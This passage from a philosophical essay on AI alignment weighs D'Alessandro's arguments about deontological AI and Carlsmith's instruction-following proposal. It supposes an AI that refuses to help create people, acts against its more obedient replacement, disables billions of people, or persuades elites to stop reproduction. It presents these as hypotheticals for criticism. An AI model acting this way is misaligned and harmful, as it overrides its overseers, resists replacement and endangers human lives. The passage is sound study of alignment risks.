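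An AI that thought it wrong to create people might refuse to help, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that its developers would probably replace it with a more obedient version. If the AI regarded that version as its future self, it might feel bound to prevent it from helping. Some deontologists hold that one should violate a few rights now to keep oneself from violating more later. An AI with this view might decide to disable about 10 billion living people to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more.

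Each step in this scenario is open to doubt. On the more usual view, a rule against killing forbids killing even to prevent more killings. It is also far from clear that an AI should treat its replacement's acts as its own. D'Alessandro's other scenario needs fewer unusual assumptions. Almost every moral theory permits honest persuasion, so an extremely persuasive AI could try to convince a few powerful people that humanity should stop reproducing.

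The scenario also points to a difference between human and artificial reflection. If most people discovered that their moral theory recommended human extinction, they would treat this as strong evidence against it. Common sense, doubt and social pressure keep them from accepting whatever conclusion an argument reaches, and D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on an AI to have the same restraints. The deontologists who give the optimist hope reflected under those restraints.

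Carlsmith's proposal avoids part of this problem because he doesn't want an AI to apply a complete moral theory. He wants it to follow instructions and to refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. It would judge each action by whether it follows instructions, even when obeying now would get the AI shut down and leave it unable to obey later. Such an AI doesn't need a view about whether people should have children. But its aversion to disobedience still has to survive its own reasoning, and Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems smarter than humans.

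One could instead add an absolute ban on serious harm to whatever moral theory an AI follows. D'Alessandro points out that almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so banning them all would leave the AI unable to act. The ban could apply only above a certain probability, say one in a million, but then the AI has no guidance when every option is above the limit. If it must choose between an action that will kill a thousand people and one that will kill everyone, it needs to be able to rank the first as better. So even an AI that never gives up its rules will sometimes have to compare outcomes.
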